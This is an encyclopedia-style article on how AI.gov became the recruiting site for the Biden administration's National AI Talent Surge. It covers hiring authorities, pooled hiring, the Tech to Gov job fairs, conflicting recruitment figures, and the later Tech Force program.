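# AI.gov and the "Join the National AI Talent Surge" recruitment campaign

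## How AI.gov became a recruiting site

AI.gov is a United States federal government website about artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in 2019 to showcase federal research and policy. In October 2023 the Biden administration made it the public website for a hiring campaign, the AI Talent Surge, under the slogan "Join the National AI Talent Surge". The campaign sought people who could apply AI in government, write and enforce rules for it, or oversee public research on it. The campaign was based on Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked on January 20, 2025.

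Most of the order dealt with subjects other than hiring. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the GAO, Congress's audit office, counted more than 100 requirements in the order, covering safety, civil rights, privacy, competition and the government's own use of AI. Agencies needed staff to carry out these requirements, and section 10.2, "Increasing AI Talent in Government", covered finding them.

### What section 10.2 required

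Section 10.2 of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is largely a list of deadlines. Three planning tasks were due within 45 days, by December 14, 2023. The heads of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending for the White House, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, had to choose the areas of government work that most needed AI staff, the kinds of people to look for, and the fastest ways to hire them. The president's deputy chief of staff for policy had to convene an AI and Technology Talent Task Force. The government's existing recruitment programs for technologists and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, had to draw up plans for rapid recruitment and start on them.

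The task force was set up to speed up and track AI hiring. It had 180 days, until April 27, 2024, to send the president a progress report with recommendations, and it delivered one dated April 26. It also had to circulate good hiring practices, direct fellowship programs toward agencies that were short of staff, and create a forum where AI specialists from different agencies could share their experience. OPM had its own deadlines, mostly 60 to 180 days, for reviewing hiring rules, arranging shared recruitment for several agencies, and advising on pay.

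Section 10.2 sets no hiring target, and the order provided no funding. Agencies had to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", so salaries had to come from whatever Congress gave them. Compliance with the order is a weak measure of success, because an agency could meet every deadline without hiring anyone. GAO picked out 13 requirements due by the end of March 2024, seven of them from section 10.2, and rated all 13 fully implemented. But it was checking only whether agencies could show that they had met the requirements, one of which was for OPM to "consider" a type of temporary appointment.

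The task force convened on November 17, 2023, four weeks ahead of its deadline. It met weekly at first and monthly from February 2024. Three White House offices ran it: the deputy chief of staff's, OSTP and OMB. The membership list in the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), its report to the president, takes in:

- OPM;
- the technology arm of the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles buildings and purchasing for the rest of government;
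- the White House personnel office;
- three councils, which bring together the agencies' chief personnel, data and AI officers.

OMB told GAO that the Office of the National Cyber Director also took part. Large employers such as the Department of Veterans Affairs were not on this list themselves and took part through the councils. They continued to do most of their own recruiting, so the task force could coordinate hiring and count hires but mostly could not hire people itself.

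The White House had a more direct tool in the tech talent programs, which recruit technologists centrally and assign them to work on other agencies' problems. The US Digital Service, then an office within OMB, hired senior technologists to rebuild services that the public uses. It had more than 200 staff in spring 2024 and had helped the Department of Homeland Security set up three trials of generative AI. The Presidential Innovation Fellows, based at GSA, were senior people who spent a year inside an agency as advisers. The US Digital Corps, also at GSA and new under Biden, gave people early in their careers a two-year fellowship that led to a permanent federal job. GAO's list of fast hiring routes also included xD, a small emerging-technology team at the Census Bureau.

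These programs were small, but they could open applications immediately. GSA reopened the Innovation Fellows competition in direct response to the order, according to GovernmentCIO Media's *Beyond the White House's Executive Order, Agencies Respond to AI*. OPM did not give the agencies new hiring permissions until the end of December.

### From showcase to jobs site

AI.gov served two other purposes before it became a recruiting site. The White House opened it in March 2019, a month after President Trump signed an order promoting AI research, to publicize the government's existing AI work. Engadget's *White House launches site to highlight AI initiatives* described it as an offshoot of the White House website. The site included Obama-era items, such as a research strategy, and newer ones, such as AI Next, a program of the military research agency DARPA.

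The Biden White House relaunched the site in May 2021, after Congress had created the National AI Initiative to coordinate federal work on AI research and training. The White House presented the new AI.gov as a place for the public to learn about the initiative through strategies, policy documents, examples of AI in use, and news from agencies and advisory boards. The initiative aimed to prepare the country's workforce for AI, but recruiting for the government was not yet part of the site's stated purpose.

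That changed with Executive Order 14110. Five days before the signing, Axios, in *White House to launch AI talent search website* (2023), reported from an unnamed source that a recruiting site would open on Monday, October 30. It was to have a portal where one résumé would count as an application for every AI job in government. (The page that appeared sent people on to separate application systems.)

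Accounts of the launch date conflict. On October 30 itself, FedScoop wrote in *Biden's new AI executive order gives several agencies more responsibility* that AI.gov was "set to reveal" a jobs portal. According to a trade-press article from early 2024, which Nordot reposted, the government launched both the surge and its website in early December.

Official statements suggest that AI.gov began recruiting on October 30. The White House fact sheet for the signing, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ends by directing readers to AI.gov "for opportunities to join the Federal AI workforce". In a GSA statement on the signing, agency head Robin Carnahan said that opportunities were "opening up at the new AI.gov" and named the Digital Corps and the Innovation Fellows as ways in. Those two programs received thousands of applications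 within two weeks, which would be hard to explain if recruiting had begun in December. FedScoop's use of the future tense is also consistent with October 30, since its reporter was writing before the formal announcement that Monday afternoon.

The December date probably comes from the order's planning deadline. Government Executive reported in *Biden administration plans a multi-agency effort to surge AI recruitment* that the surge would launch "within 45 days of the order's signing". The talent programs had that long to write their plans and start carrying them out, and a later writer counting from October 30 would arrive at a date in the first half of December.

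October 30 is a safe date for AI.gov becoming a recruiting site, but a less safe one for the page in the form most applicants saw. In its April 2024 report, the task force took credit for launching "a single front door" at ai.gov/apply, yet it did not meet until November 17. Either White House staff put the page up before the task force existed and the task force later claimed it, or that address came after the first listings. The statements about the signing mention only AI.gov, so either is possible.

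### The appeal and the three kinds of work

By January 2024, AI.gov was "primarily dedicated to recruiting", according to Lazzaro (2024) in *Attention AI experts*, a Fortune newsletter. She thought the site read like a call to service and the campaign as a whole seemed almost wartime. The order had set this tone by promising to attract "public service-oriented AI professionals", and the U.S. Digital Service's *A call to service for AI talent in the federal government* took it further that January.

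The campaign had a practical reason to emphasize service, because the government cannot match private-sector pay for technical jobs, as the AI and Tech Talent Task Force conceded. It could instead offer the work itself. Mina Hsiang, who ran the Digital Service, made this case on a podcast that Lazzaro quoted: "The problem and the impact should be deeply motivating." Lazzaro found this persuasive because, she argued, many people in the industry felt their employers had done harm and put profit first. That is plausible, but she offered no survey or other evidence for it.

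The recruiting page, *Join the National AI Talent Surge*, was brief. The opening line of a version later than the launch said the government was "rapidly hiring talent to build and govern AI" to fulfill the priorities of "the Biden-Harris Administration". This was an unusual way to advertise civil service jobs, some of them permanent, because it presented them as a way to advance a particular president's program.

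The campaign described three kinds of work. "Leverage AI in Government" meant finding, testing and launching uses of AI that would improve public services. "Build AI Regulatory Capacity" meant developing and enforcing policies to protect rights, safety and privacy. For this, the task force particularly wanted people from trust and safety, the field that works to prevent abuse and harm on technology platforms, at a time when companies were cutting such staff. "Strengthen the AI R&D Ecosystem" meant investing in research infrastructure and overseeing federally funded research. It offered little to machine-learning researchers who hoped to build frontier models, since the wording points to managing and funding other people's research through projects such as the National AI Research Resource. The order launched that resource as a pilot to give researchers and students access to computing tools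 and data.

Carnahan's statement already named all three kinds of work, but OSTP and OMB did not finish defining the specific priority activities until about six weeks later. According to GAO, the agencies involved had approved them by December 12. The three categories were broad enough to cover almost any plan, so the White House did not have to rewrite its pitch. But the delay disadvantaged people who applied in November, before the government had settled which jobs it most needed to fill.

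### Who counts as an AI hire

The order directed the task force to track "AI and AI-enabling talent" but did not define the phrase. The task force later used the definition in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum to agency heads dated March 28, 2024. It defines "AI and AI-enabling roles" as those of people with "major duties whose contributions are important for successful and responsible AI outcomes". Its 19 examples include data scientists, software engineers, economists, designers, contracting officials, human resource specialists, attorneys and, without further qualification, managers.

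The phrase "major duties" excludes an employee whose only AI work was commenting once on a chatbot purchase. But OMB did not set a minimum share of working time, say how to measure "important", or distinguish AI roles from AI-enabling ones.

The task force wanted data scientists "to build and test AI models", and those who do so clearly count as AI talent. Many data scientists do other work, such as preparing statistics or dashboards. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, but it doesn't exclude any system for being too simple. A data scientist who fits a small predictive model to benefit claims therefore counts, while one who maintains a dashboard is a doubtful case. An agency going by job title would probably count both.

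OMB's list includes attorneys, and the task force's list includes civil rights professionals who protect the public from harms such as algorithmic bias when AI is used. A lawyer who works full time on discriminatory screening software belongs in the category even if she never works with a model directly. If she handles housing cases and one in ten involves such software, those cases may be important, but two agencies could reasonably disagree about whether they amount to a major duty.

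Technical recruiters work even less directly with the technology, but the task force included those who help agencies build AI workforces, and OMB's term "human resource specialists" covers them. An agency that hires two recruiters to find AI engineers is therefore counted as having made two AI-enabling hires, even if it never hires an engineer.

The definition was deliberately broad. Section 2 of the order called for AI professionals in procurement, law, ethics and management as well as technology. Mukunda Penugonde, the deputy director of GSA's technology arm, said in the article that Nordot reposted that agencies needed engineers and data specialists, but also people in policy, procurement and product management who could make AI projects succeed. An agency that can build a model gains little if it cannot buy computing power for it or establish whether it is lawful. The definition seems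 sensible as a guide to whom to recruit, but it is a poor basis for counting because one total mixes people who build AI with people who support them in very different ways.

OPM was using a narrower test to decide which official job titles could include "AI." *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024), dated April 29, 2024, allows the term only where AI work takes up most of the employee's time. The data scientist who builds models would meet this test, the recruiter almost certainly would not, and the lawyer might, depending on whether legal work about AI counts as AI work. The surge's reported hiring totals would very likely have been smaller if it had used this test.

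In practice, the agencies made the decision. OMB asked each agency to name an AI Talent Lead to track AI hiring and send the data to OPM and OMB. Its memorandum came out five months into the campaign and three days before the end of the first period for which the task force reported hires, so agencies had to place most of those hires in the category retroactively.

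## Sending applicants from AI.gov to agency jobs

Agencies did the hiring, so AI.gov could only direct applicants to them, which it did with a list of links at ai.gov/apply. One copy of *Join the National AI Talent Surge* is undated, but it links to the task force's April 2024 report, so it is from about six months into the campaign or later.

The task force's "single front door" was a web address that led professionals to seven routes, each with its own application process. Three of them were closed until the next yearly round.

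| Route | What it offered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI roles on USAJOBS | Temporary and permanent jobs at any agency | Open |
| Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Work on the military's use of data and AI | Open |
| Homeland Security AI Corps | Work on AI across the department, from drug interdiction to disaster damage | Open |
| US Digital Service | Senior posts rebuilding public services | Open |
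| Presidential Innovation Fellows | A year as a senior adviser inside an agency | Closed |
| xD at the Census Bureau | A senior fellowship of up to four years | Closed |
| US Digital Corps | A two-year early-career fellowship | Closed |

Students could also apply for the Defense Department's SMART scholarships, which covered tuition and a stipend in 24 technical fields and guaranteed a job with the department after graduation. Another option for students was an internship in computational biology research at the National Library of Medicine. AI.gov also linked to CareerOneStop, a Labor Department site for finding AI and science jobs nationwide.

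### Two applicants

A machine-learning engineer with 15 years' experience who opened this page would have had four routes open to her, but AI.gov could not send one résumé to all of them. USAJOBS had a search page for AI jobs under an AI.gov banner, where she would have had to pick out individual vacancies. The Defense Department's AI office (CDAO) took applications by email. On its *Careers* page, it required a résumé and college transcripts, and also asked for a cover letter and a statement of interest.

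The U.S. Digital Service ran its own selection. According to its *Hiring FAQ*, engineers who got through a phone call had three or four days for a take-home assessment, followed by up to three video interviews. In a 2021 version of *Apply to USDS*, the service told rejected applicants to wait a year before reapplying. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program might have suited an applicant just as well, but it usually took applications once a year, starting in late spring, according to its *Common questions* page.

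Recent graduates had fewer choices. The U.S. Digital Corps, the only professional route designed for people starting out, was closed. When it was open, specialists reviewed each applicant's résumé and a project-based assessment, then held phone interviews with those who passed both. The Homeland Security and Defense listings did not exclude recent graduates, but both called for AI "experts". Recent graduates were also too late for the student programs, which left them with USAJOBS and a mailing list.

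The closures were routine, since the fellowships hire in yearly classes. But they were at odds with a headline about "rapidly hiring", and they made USAJOBS more important than its place as one of many links suggested.

The task force knew that USAJOBS was a weak point. In its April 2024 report, it acknowledged that candidates often find federal hiring hard to navigate. It recommended that OPM promote plain-language job descriptions, keep in touch with applicants, and assess whether the AI-branded search page was worth its cost. It also recommended that OPM explore tagging AI jobs automatically so that they would appear on that page. This suggests that tagging depended on agency staff. If so, AI vacancies that nobody had tagged could be missing from the page. The report set no deadlines for these changes.

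### Visas, but not federal jobs

AI.gov also had material for foreign nationals. Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 120 days to produce a guide for foreign AI experts on their options for working in the United States. The order, as reprinted by LexisNexis (2023), required the guide to appear on AI.gov "in multiple relevant languages". The site's page *Bring your AI Skills to the U.S.* listed temporary and permanent visas in separate tables. A scientist of "extraordinary ability", for example, could consider an O-1 visa for a temporary stay or an EB-1A to settle. Links in Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Russian led to more information.

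The visa page did not mention federal employment. Its stated aim was that "companies and technologies of the future are built here", which suggests private employers. The jobs page did not mention citizenship, so applicants had to learn the rules from each program. The Digital Service took only US citizens. The Innovation Fellows also took US nationals, which added people from American Samoa and Swains Island, and so did the Digital Corps, according to its *Application Process*. A foreign engineer could easily have assumed that the visa page's invitation covered the federal jobs and applied for one without being eligible.

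### Direct hire and temporary appointments

Whichever route an applicant took, the agency still needed legal authority to hire them. In a standard competition, personnel staff rate and rank the qualified applicants, give eligible veterans preference, and send the top names to a manager. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* puts the usual time for this process at about 100 days. Direct hire authority lets an agency skip the rating, ranking and veterans' preference and choose any qualified applicant.

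For AI positions, this authority covered six job series, the categories into which the government sorts its occupations:

- information technology specialist;
- computer scientist;
- computer engineer;
- management and program analyst;
- data scientist;
- operations researcher.

FedScoop reported that OPM had added direct hire for data science and operations research in September 2023, before Biden signed the order. OPM added the other four in December in response to the order, but the task force credited the order with all six.

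About 30% of announcements for AI and AI-enabling jobs used direct hire between the order and the task force's April 2024 report. That share looks low for a campaign meant to hire quickly, partly because the base included lawyers, designers and recruiters, whose jobs were outside the six series, and covered two months before the December memo. The percentage also counts announcements rather than people. Homeland Security was using direct hire to recruit 50 technologists for its AI Corps, and one announcement can fill many posts. The task force did not publish the number of announcements or the time each hire took, so the figure doesn't show whether direct hire made hiring faster.

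The other new authority was for excepted service appointments, which fall outside the ordinary competitive process. The task force described these as a way to bring in temporary staff for "critical AI missions". The appointments were for people who would help carry out the order. FedScoop reported that the OPM memo excluded technical AI positions and listed eligible work such as assessing an agency's AI capacity, studying its workforce and onboarding technical staff.

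### One application for several agencies

The single-résumé portal that Axios had described never appeared. The closest thing to it was pooled hiring, which the Performance.gov Team (2024) advertised in *Hiring Tech Talent to Promote Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* under the heading "One Application — Many Jobs". OPM had just given agencies a tool for finding candidates in such pools. Government Executive's *OPM unveils its latest tool to accelerate the federal hiring process* (2023) quoted OPM's argument for the tool, which was that applicants apply once and agencies fill vacancies faster because the candidates have already been assessed.

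The product of a pooled action is a shared certificate, a list of qualified candidates from which several agencies may hire. OPM's main action of this kind for the surge was for data scientists at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the government's main pay scale. OPM's application form and its later instructions to agencies show how it worked:

1. OPM posted one announcement on USAJOBS, open from January 29 to February 2, 2024. It would close sooner if 750 people applied, ClearanceJobs (2024) reported.
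2. Applicants sent transcripts and answered a questionnaire. The form from OPM (2024) asked whether they had at least a year's experience in each of three things: writing machine-learning code for business problems, drawing insights from data, and working with stakeholders. They could also opt in to having their results shared with other agencies.
3. Subject-matter experts reviewed the résumés against those requirements, and OPM put the qualified candidates on the certificate. It expected to issue certificates in April, about two months after applications closed.
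4. An agency that wanted to hire needed a funded vacancy and a trained personnel specialist to request access. It also had to certify that its own job required all three kinds of experience from the first day.
5. The agency reviewed the candidates under its own rules and sent its selections to OPM, which checked that they had not withdrawn.
6. The agency made the offer and brought the person on board through its usual process.

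If the senior engineer had the right experience, this was much better for her than filing four separate applications, but she had five days at most to find it. A similar call about two years earlier filled up within 48 hours, according to ClearanceJobs. The cap is probably there because experts have to read the résumés, and every applicant adds to their work. The graduate could not have qualified, because applicants needed experience at a level just below GS-14.

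The number of people agencies hired from this list is unknown. A one-year summary from OPM (2024) calls it a "large-scale hiring action" but gives no total. *Streamline the hiring experience through the use of pooled/shared hiring actions*, a general OPM goal, set a target of 28 actions and 700 hires by September 30, 2025, an average of 25 hires per action. If the data scientist action had reached its cap of 750 applicants and led to 25 hires, agencies would have hired one applicant in 30.

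### Why shared lists go unused

In spring 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, published an essay by a former OMB official who had worked on pooled hiring under Biden. *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* argues that the government pools only the first half of the process. Agencies share an announcement and an assessment, but each then interviews candidates and makes offers on its own timetable. Candidates wait, take other jobs, or drop off the list when it expires. The essay proposes pooling the second half too, with shared interview days and offers within 48 hours.

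Agencies also distrusted screening they had not done themselves, and OPM's rules required them to check that another agency's criteria suited their own job, so some screened candidates again. In *Cross-Government Hiring* (2025), its instructions for using the list from the data scientist action, OPM warned that an agency "bears sole responsibility" for deciding that the announcement fits its vacancy, which a cautious personnel office would take as a reason to start over.

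Many managers never learned that a list existed, and the hiring software did not prompt them to look for one. In August 2024 OPM and OMB told agencies to review existing shared certificates before opening new announcements. According to the FAS publication, agencies mostly didn't do this. Their needs also changed while they waited for the list of candidates.

The essay relies mainly on its author's experience, and it includes successes, such as the Agriculture Department hiring 39 personnel specialists from one certificate. The Presidential Management Fellows, a general early-career program that ended in 2025, provides better evidence for the essay's central claim. OPM chose the finalists centrally, and agencies decided whom to interview and hire. The Institute for Law & AI notes that, on average, half of the finalists over the program's last ten years never got a federal job. Long agency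 timelines may have driven some away, but agencies also had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which would have discouraged them from hiring even if the interviews had been quick.

### After the order

When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he also imposed a hiring freeze. The recruiting page lost both its legal basis and most of the jobs it could direct applicants to. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology projects, now lists the National AI Talent Surge as inactive. In July 2025 the administration began using AI.gov to present its AI Action Plan, returning the site to roughly its original purpose of publicizing federal AI policy.

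Parts of the hiring system remained in place after the page was gone. The February 3, 2025 version of OPM's instructions for the data scientist list still let agencies select from it if they could confirm that the vacancy was exempt from the freeze. Exempt jobs included those in immigration enforcement, national security and public safety, and those providing Social Security, Medicare or veterans' benefits. In December 2025, Hinton (2025) again reminded agencies of the special rules they could use to recruit AI staff, in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*.

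Two days before that reminder, OPM announced the US Tech Force, a plan to bring 1,000 technologists into government for two-year terms. By then, the administration had pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of their jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The Tech Force has its own website, but much of its method is familiar. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025) described it as pooled hiring, and *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026) pointed out that the Biden administration had also used multi-agency postings and tech recruiting programs.

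OPM recruits and tests the candidates, and agencies choose, hire and pay them. Applicants take an outside technical assessment, and then OPM reviews their résumés and interviews them. About 40 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, have agreed to help train recruits and to lend managers, who take leave from their employers.

The closest comparison to Tech Force is the Digital Corps, which has not taken on a class since Trump returned to office. The Digital Corps started fellows in Washington at $86,000 and was meant to lead to permanent jobs. Tech Force pays $150,000 to $200,000 and places recruits at GS-14, the same grade as the experienced data scientists of 2024. Its recruits are not necessarily expected to stay. One person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants reaching agencies lacked the experience typical of that grade.

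Hiring began slowly. OPM released its first two shared certificates in March 2026 (Federal News Network, *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*, 2026). FedScoop reported that they listed 353 candidates for software engineering and 201 for data science. By May, agencies had hired 180 to 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June, when OPM director Scott Kupor listed 911 qualified candidates in three Tech Force pools in his memo *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026). Kupor also told agencies to check existing pools before opening duplicate announcements, almost the same instruction his predecessors had given in 2024.

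These delays came after the list was made, as the FAS essay had predicted. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that agencies were not used to hiring from central lists, and the Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained of lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's cloud security program, said on LinkedIn that veterans' preference was another obstacle, and his agency then temporarily put him on leave. Tech Force hires through Schedule A, a form of excepted service appointment. Direct hire, which OPM used for the 2024 data scientists, would have avoided the preference.

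The pace then picked up. On November 17, 2026, Kupor said "just about 500 engineers" were working in agencies, half the goal for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is twice the roughly 250 people OPM credited to the AI Talent Surge in its first year, although the surge's total included AI-enabling staff at every agency and Tech Force counts only its own recruits. The increase fits the FAS essay's concession that pooled hiring works as long as OPM's leaders and the White House keep pressing agencies to use it.

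Kupor now wants to recruit for individual departments. OPM and NASA started NASA Force in March 2026, and the Pentagon followed with its own track in June. Graham (2026), in *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*, describes the Pentagon track as part of the larger program. Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, reports that more are planned. Candidates who apply to one department's track know where the job will be, but they lose some of the advantage of applying once to many agencies.

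## Recruiting at job fairs, in industry and in universities

AI.gov could help only people already looking for a government job. To find others, the campaign used Tech to Gov, a series of free online job fairs that a coalition of nonprofits had started nine months before Biden signed the order. Officials also pitched government work in interviews and at a recruiting event in Silicon Valley. In mid-2024 the White House turned to universities and foundations, whose help would take longer to produce recruits.

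### Why nonprofits started the fairs

Jennifer Anastasoff, who helped found the US Digital Service, said in Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* that after she left the White House in 2017, she kept getting calls from people who needed technologists for government work. She later co-founded the Tech Talent Project, a nonpartisan group that tries to get more technical leaders hired into government. She thought many technologists wanted to serve but couldn't understand the job descriptions or were put off by the long hiring process.

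Technology companies cut more than 154,000 workers in 2022, according to a tracker cited in Government Executive's *OPM Pushes to Rebrand Government and Capitalize on Tech Layoffs* (2023). The Tech Talent Project and a dozen other organizations, including FAS, formed Tech to Gov to reach people affected by layoffs, hiring freezes and rescinded job offers. One of these organizations, the Volcker Alliance, a nonprofit that works to strengthen the public-sector workforce, had run online job fairs before and supplied the technology.

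The organizers put the first fair together in about eight weeks and hoped for 250 candidates and 20 agencies. The fair, held on January 18, 2023, drew 1,887 candidates, who had 3,890 one-on-one conversations with representatives of more than 55 agencies, according to FedManager's *Connecting Tech Talent with Opportunities to Serve in Government*.

OPM co-hosted the fair because agencies were struggling to fill technology jobs. Over three years, they had posted more than 2,400 IT jobs and then taken them down without hiring anyone. OPM adviser Kyleigh Russ also wanted to meet people who might join later. In Federal News Network's *OPM pitches federal IT as new career path*, she talked about going back to them "in one, five, ten years".

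OPM opened a USAJOBS page for technology vacancies to go with the fair. Agencies had to label each vacancy "TechToGov" for it to appear there, according to OPM's *USAJOBS Tech to Gov recruitment flyer*. The later AI jobs page probably used similar labels.

OPM was a partner in the national fairs through April 2024 and then became a paying client. Tech to Gov's *Upcoming Events* describes OPM as "contracting with" the Volcker Alliance and the Tech Talent Project to host a new series, with three fairs planned for the fiscal year that began in October 2024. The new series was for federal jobs, whereas the earlier fairs had also included state employers and usually city employers.

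### What happened at a fair

The fairs lasted four hours, and candidates registered and uploaded a résumé in advance. Before the October 2023 fair, Technology Transformation Services, GSA's technology arm, invited people on its mailing list to information sessions about its vacancies (*TTS Hiring Info Sessions*, 2023). Before the April 2024 fair, volunteers offered free 15-minute résumé reviews.

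At the event, candidates could watch panels of people who had moved from industry into government, or demonstrations of government software such as the tax agency's free filing system. The main attraction was the chance to talk to recruiters. Agencies sorted through the candidates and scheduled one-on-one screening calls with those who interested them. Candidates could also apply during the event, and the AI and Tech Talent Task Force reported that some agencies assessed people and made tentative offers on the spot. Those agencies still had to complete the hires afterward.

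For six months after the April 2024 fair, agencies could search more than 1,000 uploaded résumés and consider candidates who had left without an offer, according to the Volcker Alliance's *Tech to Gov Job Fair Draws Over 800 Candidates*. AI.gov offered no similar résumé search. However, an uploaded résumé wasn't a formal application, and agencies still had to take any promising candidates through the usual hiring process.

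The number of recruiters limited how many candidates a fair could admit. At the first fair, 242 representatives averaged 16 conversations each, or one every 15 minutes for four hours. In October 2024 the average was about 15 conversations. To admit many more candidates, the organizers would have had to shorten the calls or persuade agencies to send more staff.

### Three fairs during the campaign

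The task force reported its best result from the fair on October 24, 2023. It said that 32 federal agencies promoted about 100 roles to 4,500 "prospective applicants" and made over 100 hires as a result. That would be an unusually high success rate, given that only half of the technical expert jobs posted on USAJOBS had led to a hire before OPM and the Digital Service began testing whether technical experts should assess applicants. The task force did not explain how agencies traced hires to the fair, and some of the roles may have had several openings.

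Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about AI recruiting. The fair took place six days before Biden signed the order and more than three weeks before the task force first met. Its invitation listed engineers, designers, data analysts and technical recruiters, but did not mention AI. The hires suggest that a fair could fill technology jobs, but it is not known how many of those jobs involved AI.

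The job fair on April 18, 2024, was the first to focus on AI and AI-enabling talent. The organizers wanted people with at least ten years' work experience, according to the Volcker Alliance's *Tech to Gov National Forum and Job Fair*, so the fair did not help the recent graduates who had few choices on AI.gov. More than 800 people met representatives of 21 federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Internal Revenue Service. The task force counted over 1,700 "screening calls, interviews, and connections", about two per person. The task force sent its report to the president eight days after the fair, too soon to count hires from it.

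The first fair under OPM's contract, held on October 31, 2024, was open to all experience levels and technical fields. OPM reported that more than 2,000 people registered and about 3,400 more joined a waitlist. Over 200 representatives of 30 federal agencies held about 3,000 conversations. Just over 1,300 people attended, according to the Volcker Alliance's *National Tech to Gov Virtual Hiring Forum and Job Fair*. Roughly 700 registered people therefore did not attend while thousands were on the waitlist, unless the organizers gave some of their places to others.

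### Why the counts conflict

The table counts registrants, attendees, conversations and hires separately for all five fairs held by the end of 2024, because much of the confusion comes from mixing them up. One of the five was a smaller fair for southern states, and its attendance figure comes from the Volcker Alliance's *Alliance Partners on Southern Regional Tech to Gov Virtual Forum*. A dash means that the organizers and federal officials cited here gave no figure.

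| Fair | Registered | Attended | Conversations | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 18, 2023 | – | 1,887 | 3,890 | – |
| July 13, 2023 (southern states) | – | Nearly 600 | – | – |
| October 24, 2023 | – | Over 1,400 | – | Over 100 |
| April 18, 2024 (senior AI talent) | Over 1,700 | Over 800 | About 1,750 | – |
| October 31, 2024 | Over 2,000 | Over 1,300 | About 3,000 | – |

The conflict over April is easy to resolve. OPM's 1,700 were registrants, and fewer than half of them turned up.

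The task force counted 4,500 "prospective applicants" for the October 2023 fair, more than three times the 1,400 attendees the Volcker Alliance reported in *National Tech to Gov Forum & Job Fair Draws Hundreds of Candidates*. The larger number is almost certainly not attendance. Government Executive reported in July 2024 that nearly 4,700 people had attended at least one of the first four fairs. If 4,500 had come to the October fair, the other three would have added only about 200 people, yet the first fair alone drew 1,887. The task force may have counted everyone who tried to register, since the fair filled up and had a waitlist.

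The organizers' attendance figures for those four fairs add up to just under 4,700. The magazine's number therefore looks like total attendance, which counts people once for each fair they attended, so the number of different people was probably lower.

The figure "nearly 4,700" appeared again in November 2024, in the headline of Tech to Gov's *Federal Tech Hiring Initiative Sees Record-Breaking Demand* (2024), this time as the number of technologists "seeking public service roles". The organizers may have reused the old total, or they may have added the 1,300 people who attended in October to the 3,400 on the waitlist, which also makes 4,700. The claim of a record depends on registrations and the waitlist, because the first fair had more attendees and more conversations.

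Federal News Network's *Federal agencies hired 30,000 IT experts over last 4 years* reported that the fairs had helped 3,000 technologists "find work" over the past year. This is the least believable figure, because only about 2,200 people attended the October 2023 and April 2024 fairs, and the latest fair had taken place days before the article. The reporter may have mistaken conversations or contacts for hires.

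A month after the first fair, Government Executive's *OPM's Event to Attract Laid Off Tech Workers Was Popular* (2023) noted that hiring data was unavailable, so nobody could tell how well the event had worked. The organizers later reported that more than half of the agencies at the October 2024 fair considered the candidates a fit "now or in the future", but this could include people whom no agency hired.

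### Pitching to technologists

The White House science office also recruited outside the fairs, publishing a call to service on January 29, 2024, that the U.S. Digital Service also posted. The office argued that no other employer offered such a range of problems, since the government is an insurer, a disaster responder, and a food and drug inspector. AI could help the government process disability claims or predict failures in air safety equipment. Regulators also needed engineers who could check whether hiring software was biased.

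Arati Prabhakar, who ran the science office, presented joining the government as the next chapter in American scientific achievement, according to Lazzaro. Mina Hsiang of the Digital Service wanted people who were "excited about increasing trust in government".

The Department of Homeland Security recruited for its AI Corps in Mountain View, California, in February 2024. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas told a small crowd that the department could put AI to good use while protecting privacy and fighting criminal uses of it. Remote work was one of the audience's top questions, and officials said they were very open to it, according to Axios' *Homeland Security seeks AI talent from Silicon Valley* (2024). Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, admitted that he had seen more paper in his first weeks in government than in his entire career before that.

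These appeals were based on the assumption that technologists needed a reason to apply. Anastasoff thought many already had one and needed help getting through the hiring process. The waitlist of 3,400 people supports her view, although nobody reported how many of them were qualified or had experience with AI. If she was right, more speeches would mostly have added people to the waitlist, and more recruiters and faster hiring would have helped more.

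### Appeals to universities and foundations

In June 2024 Deirdre Mulligan, the principal deputy US chief technology officer, called for a stronger "culture of public service across the tech ecosystem", from academia to industry. She asked organizations to email the White House science office about what they were already doing, so that it could publicize their progress later that summer.

In July, the White House announced a long list of commitments at an event for government technologists. News reports put the total at almost $100 million, and FedManager's *Nearly $100 Million in Funding to Improve Federal Tech Hiring* gave it as $96 million. Despite that headline, little of the money was for federal hiring.

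About half of the funding came from the government. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research and education, committed at least $48 million: $32 million to expand hands-on training in emerging technologies, and at least $16 million for work on the ethical, legal and social effects of technology.

Most of the rest came from foundations that support "public interest technology", the use of technical skills for public benefit in or outside government. The Ford Foundation promised more than $20 million, partly for a new institute at a historically Black college or university. The Siegel Family Endowment promised $20 million over three years, half of it for a national system to develop and coordinate technology talent. Together with two other foundations, they added $7 million through 2025.

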